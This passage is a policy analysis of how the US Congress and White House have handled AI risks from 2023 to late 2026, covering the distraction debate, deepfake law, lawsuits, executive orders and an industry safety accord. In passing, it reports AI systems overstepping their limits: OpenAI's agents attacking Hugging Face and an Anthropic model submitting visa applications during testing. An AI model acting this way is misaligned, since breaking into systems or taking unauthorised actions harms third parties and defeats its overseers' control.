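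Omaar objected to the language of the warnings, especially the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised that April. She compared it to the old charge that genetic engineers were "playing God", which casts scientists as arrogant and bound to fail. Schumer had spoken of a "digital god" when he opened the forum. Her objection is a good reason to describe the dangers plainly, but it does not affect how likely they are. Omaar also doubted the value of an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate panel, because research on AI safety was so thin that the panel might reach only "a brittle consensus".

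Young told reporters that it would be easy to sort every risk into "doomsday" and "not doomsday", but that "there are many gradations in between". He wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. This would be useful because a scam that empties one bank account, an attack that closes a hospital and a pandemic differ by degrees. To decide what to do first, senators would need to know how likely each harm is and how much a law would reduce it, as well as how severe it is.

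### The distraction argument

Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team before becoming an investor, gave the senators the core of the distraction argument. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he wrote that leaders in Congress and the White House have "limited bandwidth", and that sensational worries might distract them from products that are actually risky. With its assumptions filled in, the argument runs:

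1. Legislators have little attention to give to AI.
2. Attention to extinction reduces their attention to present harms.
3. Present harms are certain, while extinction is speculative.
4. Measures against one do little to prevent the other.
5. So Congress should deal with present harms first.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the claim, common in the press, that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and turns politicians towards future dangers. They found little evidence of any of these effects. For example, the success of ChatGPT explains the investment better, and in 2024 Newsom signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047. Uuk is not a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. But he and his colleagues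 concede that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might not help control a superintelligence.

The first premise is largely true. Senate floor time is scarce, as the fate of many AI bills shows, though several committees can work on different bills at once. The second is much more doubtful.

### Do the two compete for attention?

The best experimental evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Everyone then rated different harms.

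| Effect of reading about extinction | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
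| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

These significance judgments allow for the number of effects the researchers tested. Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

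The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about extinction without worrying less about fraud or bias. They are weaker evidence about Congress, because participants could rate every harm highly, while a senator who spends an afternoon on one hearing cannot spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

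Researchers have also counted what official documents discuss. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used a language model's classifications of 684 federal AI documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. A document could fall into several categories:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
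|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fewer than 6% of the documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, so fear of rogue AI clearly did not dominate federal policy. But mass harm received more attention than discrimination, and nobody knows how many documents on discrimination officials would have written if they had never heard the extinction warnings. The count also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and it ends before the alarm of summer 2026. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risks likewise made up only about 3.5% of the risks that a language model identified in news stories.

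Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach agreed with Haven that present harms received too little attention, but argued that the causes were promises of enormous future benefits, the belief that nobody can stop AI's progress, and rivalry with China. Even Russell, one of the most worried witnesses, estimated that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach analysed themes and did not measure how long the senators spent on each subject. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the subcommittee did not ignore present harms.

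The same senators often work on both catastrophic risks and present harms. Blumenthal is a sponsor of both the leading child-safety bill and the bill to test frontier models. The Commerce Committee approved the child-safety bill about two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Concern about one danger may help with the other if it persuades senators that they can no longer leave AI to the companies.

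### Does certainty settle the matter?

The third premise is mostly true. Deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud have already harmed people, while an AI takeover remains hypothetical. Haven told the senators that hypothetical threats were "unprovable and unfalsifiable", and that the evidence about AI was nothing like the evidence about nuclear weapons when governments acted to control them. The contrast with nuclear weapons has weakened since 2023, because the behavior of OpenAI's agents has provided some evidence about loss of control.

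People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, so an unlikely disaster can still be worth preparing for. Whether extinction should take priority over present harms depends on how likely it is as well as how bad it would be.

Ng tried to break the probability that AI would wipe out humanity into steps. He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other AI systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that the leading system would gain the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100. The product is less than 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng called this a hypothetical illustration of the method.

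Ng's figure implies an average of eight deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people, so a law that prevented a few dozen suicides would do more good. The low end of Hinton's range, a 10% chance within thirty years, implies about 27 million deaths a year, more than almost any present harm could cause. People who disagree about priorities may therefore disagree only about the probability.

Ng based his first two numbers on the assumptions that AI systems would understand that they should obey the law and would raise the alarm about one that did not. The attack on Hugging Face weakened those assumptions. If the first chance were 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 2, the combined chance would be 1 in 20,000, or an average of 4,000 deaths a year. These numbers are as speculative as Ng's, but they show how much the answer depends on the numbers chosen.

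A fair comparison would also account for how much a law could reduce each harm. Congress might reasonably act first on a smaller harm if it knew how to prevent most of it but did not know how to reduce the larger one.

### What has become law

Bills on present harms have fared better in Congress so far than bills on catastrophic risks. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. None of the bills on frontier models had become law by early December 2026.

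The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Websites that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

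The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could begin enforcing the removal rule in May 2026. The rule does not mention "digital forgeries", the act's term for deepfakes, so a court might decide that it covers only real images. The FTC tells websites that it covers both. Critics worry that websites will remove lawful images to be safe, since the act gives the person who posted an image no way to appeal.

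This law was easier to pass than a law on frontier models, partly because victims of the harm it addresses could tell Congress what had happened to them. One was a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate circulated fake nude images of her. People respond more strongly to such a person than to a statistic. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much money to help a named, hungry girl as to help millions of people described in statistics. Nobody knows who the victims of a future pandemic would be, and nobody will ever find out if a safety law prevents it.

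The remedy was also narrow. Removing an image costs a company little and does not affect how it trains its models. Legislators could copy laws that states had been passing for 12 years, and the highest courts of six states had upheld such laws against free-speech challenges. Existing police, judges and the FTC could enforce the new law. The frontier bills, by contrast, would require new offices to apply tests that experts are still developing.

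But many present harms lack these advantages. A woman rejected by a hiring program may never learn that it treated her differently from a man, and proving it may require records of thousands of other applicants. Congress has found it much harder to agree on discrimination than on deepfakes, for reasons mostly unrelated to the risk of extinction.

Even children's safety bills, which have strong support in both parties, are hard to pass once they go beyond a narrow remedy. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a new version (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The wider package would also require AI companies to protect children's privacy and let parents manage their children's use of chatbots (Birnbaum 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child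 Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House had passed its own measure in June. The main dispute was over the Senate's demand, left out of the House measure, that companies take "reasonable care" to prevent harm to children. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Supporters of the frontier bills are similarly divided over whether to impose binding duties or only require disclosure.

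### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State officials can act without Congress. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued it on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

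These are allegations, and the states may struggle to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, since a suicide usually has several causes. But a claim that a company misled customers about its product can succeed without such proof. *Visible to the Court* (2026) argues that researchers often treat law as a future remedy for AI's harms, even though federal courts are already dealing with those harms.

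Lawsuits can address some dangerous accidents as well as present harms, as California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face shows. The evidence companies must hand over in such cases may also reveal how they test their models.

### Cases that fit neither side

Job loss is hard to classify as a present harm or a catastrophic risk because it could range from ordinary to catastrophic. American employers normally lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month. In one hypothetical case, AI eliminates 1% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs each year, and the 1.6 million people affected are fewer than the normal total for one month. In another, it eliminates 20% within two years, which adds about 1.3 million layoffs a month, and many of those people might not find other work that AI couldn't do. The second case would be a national emergency even if AI killed nobody.

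Job loss also has no one obviously to blame. An employer who replaces workers with software is usually acting legally, so neither a ban on dangerous models nor a lawsuit would help much. Workers would need retraining, unemployment benefits or a share of the profits, which are matters of ordinary economic policy. This may explain why so few of the documents that Hung and colleagues examined contain detailed measures on job loss. Both the witnesses who warn of extinction and those who speak for today's victims can easily leave the problem to others.

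The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a different kind of hard case. It killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the school's destruction on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

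Nobody has publicly established whether AI selected the school or whether an officer would have caught the error with more time. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but said a human makes the final decision. Even if a human does, an officer with only seconds to check each target may do little more than approve what the system suggests.

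The strike killed more than twice as many people as California's threshold for a catastrophe requires. But California's definition would probably exclude the strike if a person meaningfully supervised the decision, or if it was a lawful act of the federal government. The children were identifiable victims, but they were foreigners, and American courts rarely hear claims over combat abroad, so their families have little chance of using the remedies that have made other present harms easier to address. Addressing such cases would require rules on how armed forces use AI, which most child-safety and frontier-AI bills do not contain.

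### Can the same tools serve both?

Haven shared the distraction argument's conclusion but disagreed with its fourth premise. She thought testing, impact assessments and human supervision would protect people from discrimination now and help reveal new dangers later. As an example, she cited research that tested whether AI could design poisons. Ng also wanted large AI companies to disclose more and government agencies to get more funding to estimate the risks.

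If Haven is right, Congress has less need to choose between catastrophic risks and present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about doomsday, and suggests that people can care about both kinds of risk and how they are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can themselves make an existential catastrophe more likely. For example, a public that no longer trusts any source of information may respond badly to a pandemic.

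The tools do overlap, but each would have to work differently:

| Tool | For a present harm | For a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check whether a hiring program treats equally qualified men and women alike | Check whether a model helps novices make a nerve agent |
| Disclosure | Tell applicants that a program assessed them, and publish its error rates | Report an AI agent's escape to the government, which may keep the details secret |
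| Liability | Make the company compensate the people it harmed | Make the company pay for smaller accidents, since it could never pay for the largest |

A hiring program may also use far too little computation to fall under a frontier law, and a weapons test would not detect its bias. Ng made the same point to the senators when he compared a large AI model to a powerful electric motor, which might drive a car or a weapon. He thought governments should regulate those uses rather than the motor. This is a good argument for separate rules on hiring and medicine, but it is much weaker for a model that can break into other computers before anyone has put it to use.

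Efforts to address catastrophic risks and present harms could most easily share the legal powers behind the tests. An office that can demand records, inspect a model and protect whistleblowers could use those powers to investigate either a biased medical program or a rogue AI agent. It would need different experts for each, and Congress would have to protect both budgets, or the more frightening danger might still get most of the money.

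### Would the rules help China?

Another objection to rules on either kind of harm is that any new burden on American companies will help China, whose companies will not accept the same limits, and that Chinese leadership in AI would be worse than the harm the rules prevent. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked the forum whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the most advanced AI. The day's other forum, on national security, dealt largely with keeping up with China. Leach found the same concern in the subcommittee's hearings. For example, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators to balance security against "preserving the U.S. lead".

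The objection has little force against most laws on present harms. Removing a deepfake within 48 hours doesn't slow the training of a new model, and a Chinese company that offers a chatbot to American children would have to obey the same child-safety rules as OpenAI.

It is more serious for rules on frontier models, though how much delay they cause depends on how Congress writes them. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and each new model has to wait a month for testing, while Chinese companies face no delay. If the Americans can start training the next model during the test, every release comes a month late, and the lead falls to five months and stays there. If they have to wait for approval before starting, they lose another month with each model, and the lead is gone after six models.

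Since August 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These rules are largely about political control, and another witness, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia, warned the senators not to copy China's approach. But the rules show that China's government is willing to burden its AI companies when it fears what they might do.

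The objection is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, which could give up the lead without making Chinese models any safer. It is weakest against rules that prevent theft or loss of control, because a lead does little good if a rival can steal the model, and an American system that escaped its developer's control could harm Americans even if China was behind.

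## What Congress and the White House have done since 2023

Senators can warn about AI without giving anything up, so their speeches are weak evidence of how seriously they take the danger. Votes, laws and budgets are better evidence, because they use up time, money or political support.

### A scale of commitment

| Action | What it costs | Example concerning catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Almost nothing | Romney's smallpox warning, 2023 |
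| Hearing or briefing | An afternoon and some staff work | The "Rogue AI" hearing, 2026 |
| Bill | Drafting, and a public position that opponents can attack | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, 2025 |
| Committee vote | A place on a crowded agenda, and members' votes on the record | A bill by Thune and Klobuchar on high-stakes uses of AI, 2024 |
| Floor action | The Senate's scarcest time, unless nobody objects | Warner's attempt to pass his safety bill, which Cruz blocked in 2026 |
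| Binding law | Somebody has to obey it | Minor provisions in the yearly defence acts |
| Money and staff | Something else goes without | $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, 2024 |

The examples become weaker towards the bottom of the table. The defence act passed in December 2024, for instance, made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The policy resembles the bill Markey introduced in 2023 but places no duty on any AI company.

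The scale measures commitment, not wisdom, since a member who thinks the warnings are wrong has good reason to do nothing about them.

### Biden's order and its repeal

The strongest federal measure on catastrophic AI risk was Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. The order's opening lists fraud, discrimination and lost jobs alongside risks to national security.

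The executive order's firmest rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model's weights and share its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The order did not let officials stop a model's release, whatever the safety tests showed.

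Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never put the reporting rule into law, so Trump could end it on his own. A White House fact sheet from June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

Congress had more than a year to act while Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House. Schumer's nine forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024, which recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research and left committees to draft safety rules. Two months earlier, Congress had provided $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. That $10 million is a small fraction of what a company spends developing one leading model.

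### The fight over state laws

The Senate's one lopsided vote on AI regulation removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had passed the bill in May 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on most such laws. Cruz's Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise with him, abandoned it and then moved to strike the moratorium. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted with her, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against.

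The vote was a recorded floor decision, so it ranks high on the scale, though it left the law unchanged. But it is poor evidence that senators were worried about catastrophe. Blackburn was mainly concerned about children and about musicians whose voices AI could copy, and other senators objected to overriding the states.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

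A president cannot override state laws by executive order, so this one could work only through lawsuits and financial pressure. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

### The June 2026 order

By the middle of 2026 the administration had come to want some testing of its own. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, asked agencies to set up a voluntary process within 60 days:

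1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

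The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company gave officials a model on 1 March, it could pass the model to selected banks and utilities on 31 March and sell it to everyone later. Officials might therefore have the model for more than 30 days before the public could use it.

But they would have no power to act on what they learned. If the NSA found on the 29th day that the model could break into power companies, the developer could still release it. The order says that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, though Congress could still create one.

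The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent, or that deceived its developer, would not become a covered model for that reason.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation and the calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down put pressure on this voluntary approach. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described an unusual reversal in which companies were asking for rules that the government was declining to write. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

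On social media, Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

He was partly right about existing powers. Prosecutors can charge people who use AI to break into computers, and in a June order he told them to prioritize such cases. But criminal law mostly acts after harm has occurred, and it is poorly suited to rogue agents, as Ohm told senators later that month.

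Johnson made a more careful case the next day, saying he thought the fear that AI would wipe out humanity was overstated. He also argued that the companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down, since "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". He said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

A company can decide on its own not to train its next model, but Amodei had asked for government help because rivals that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. A moratorium could raise concerns about competition with China, but most of the bills on frontier models, including the bipartisan one from Obernolte and Trahan, did not propose one.

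The most promising talks in the Senate were about a bill by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Klobuchar, which built on one the two had got through committee in 2024. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was also working on it. The group had unusual influence because it included both him and Thune. On 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) wrote in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the talks could advance that week and that OpenAI was their strongest supporter among the companies.

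The talks did not advance. Thune wondered whether the bill would get "any traction". John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect any AI proposal to get a vote before the election. Cantwell was not part of the negotiations and opposed a light-touch approach. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, a week after Coxon's posts.

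On 16 September Sanders held his private briefing for members of both parties. That day John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, quoted him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and was unlikely to pass soon after them. Kennedy's proposal was modest because it would have ensured only that the switch existed, and a company that has lost control of a model already has strong reason to switch it off.

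On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up the bill before the lame duck, the session between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. The same day, Cruz blocked Warner's AI safety bill by objecting to unanimous consent, and Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

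Johnson attended the White House event. He promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

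### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The term "super intelligence" comes from another order Trump signed that day, which told federal agencies to use it for artificial intelligence. The accord therefore applies to frontier models in general, whether or not they outperform people.

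It set no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, naming Musk's company as SpaceX:

| Commitment in the accord | What it involves | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
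| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

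The order of the deadlines is a weakness. Companies have to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to check against. A company could also meet the December deadline just by signing a contract because, as Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods for evaluating them.

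The auditor's question is also narrow. A company could pass its audit because its controls work as designed, even if the design is too weak to contain its newest model.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a similar voluntary promise to the Biden White House in July 2023. They said they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. Three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2023 promise did not cover research models used only inside a company, whereas the 2026 accord covers training as well as use.

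The accord's one real advantage is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, each will have an outside auditor about three months after signing, whereas most of the SAFE Act's rules would take 18 months to begin. The accord would be a useful stopgap if Congress were also working on a law, but it is a poor substitute for one because a company can drop out when the commitments become expensive.

The task force that agreed on the dates is called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. No act of Congress gives it powers of its own, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

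An incident at Anthropic prompted the force's first action. One of the company's models had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning is stricter in tone than the accord, but the force has no legal powers, so its effect depends on what other agencies are willing to do.

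### Does a company need permission to release a model?

No federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, and neither the June order nor the accord changes that. Companies still have strong reasons to cooperate. The government is a large customer, and officials can cause problems for a company in many other ways.

Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while the companies suggested ideas that would let them keep their federal contracts. Some members of Congress attacked this approach as "ad-hoc". Hawley was glad the administration was testing models informally, but wanted to "put a little more process around it".

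Companies are therefore expected to cooperate, but one willing to risk its government contracts could still release a model over officials' objections. So the government has more influence over a company that sells to the Pentagon than over one that sells only to consumers, even though the second company's model may be just as dangerous.

Secrecy makes the arrangement hard to judge, because the public might never learn that officials had persuaded a company to hold back a dangerous model, or that they had let a favoured company release one too early. A law would at least have to specify who decides and on what grounds.

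### The midterms and the defence bill

Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. The result changes who will negotiate but has less effect on what can become law, because Trump remains president until January 2029 and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

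The most likely route for an AI provision before then was the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members often attach measures to it that could not pass alone. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The same month the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to use the defence bill to make sure that the Pentagon met its legal and ethical obligations in developing military AI.

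The 8 December text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for automated tools that manage the data security of AI systems. The programme could make military AI harder to steal from or tamper with, but it would not test whether a frontier model was safe.

Even if every member agreed on the danger, Congress would still face obstacles, because the leading proposals would go to several committees. Leaders could create a select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject, with members from each of these committees, but they would have to give it the power to send bills to the floor. Without that power, it could only hold hearings and publish reports, which Congress has already done. A House task force on AI that Obernolte led with the Democrat Ted Lieu made 89 recommendations in December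 2024, and Congress has not turned them into a law on frontier models.

### What polls have asked

Polls show broad support for AI safety rules, though the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Pollster and date | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Agreeing or disagreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
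| Pew Research Center, fieldwork in 2024 | Worrying more that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or that it will go too far | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |

Gallup's question is the most useful of the three because it made people accept a downside. But it combined AI safety with data security, so someone who cared only about identity theft would have chosen the same answer as someone who feared extinction. It also did not mention losing ground to China, the downside that Johnson and other opponents of regulation stress most.

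People may also agree that a danger matters without thinking about it much. When Rethink Priorities asked people which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, only about 4% chose AI, far fewer than chose nuclear war. A senator who votes against a safety bill that 80% of voters favour in principle may lose few votes if hardly any of them choose a candidate based on that issue. All three polls came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.

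### Why Congress has passed so little

Since January 2025, party control has been a good explanation for why Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Republicans have held both chambers and the White House, and few want to spend effort on a bill that their president calls unnecessary. But Democrats also passed no such law while they held the Senate and the presidency, though Republicans controlled the House from 2023. Democrats generally want heavier regulation, but Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that members of both parties disagree among themselves. Hawley, a Republican, has proposed stricter federal testing than many Democrats have.

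Doubt about the warnings is the explanation that people who fear extinction most often overlook. Johnson chose not to act because he thought the warnings were exaggerated, and he said so. Anyone who agrees with him would be right not to burden a valuable industry. Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still thought the industry should start by regulating itself through something like a "Manhattan Project," parts of which Congress could later make law. His position would be reasonable if the industry's rules carried penalties, but the accord has none.

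Preemption is a better explanation than doubt for why the Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz talks failed, because all three wanted a bill. Many Republicans want a national standard in place of state laws, and companies want one set of rules. Cantwell and some other Democrats will not give up state laws for a weak federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's bill ran into the same problem. Roll Call reported that it was unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats because it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

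This dispute has become harder to settle. In 2023 no state had a law on frontier models, so Democrats would have given up little by accepting preemption. Now they would have to give up California's and New York's laws, so the federal standard would have to be better than both to be worth the trade.

Lobbying adds to the difficulty. In 2025 investors and executives, including Brockman and the firm Andreessen Horowitz, backed the political fund Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules. Donors who want to prevent a law have an advantage, because a bill can be stopped at many stages. But the companies do not all want the same policy, and OpenAI supported the Senate talks that failed.

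Committee rivalries and the election calendar matter less, because a bill that the president and both parties' leaders wanted would pass despite them, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did.

These obstacles can stop a bill even if none of them is very large. If a bill had a 70% chance (a figure invented for illustration) of surviving each of the six steps from committee to signature, its overall chance would be about 12%. If opponents halved its chance at one step, the total would fall to about 6%. The president's opposition affects several steps, since it discourages committee chairs and floor leaders long before a bill reaches his desk.

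Trump's view is therefore the most important obstacle for now, and preemption is the second. Even if he agreed to turn the accord into law, as its text allows, Congress would still have to decide what happened to state laws. He might sign a bill if the two parties settled preemption first, because he has wanted a single national standard since 2025.
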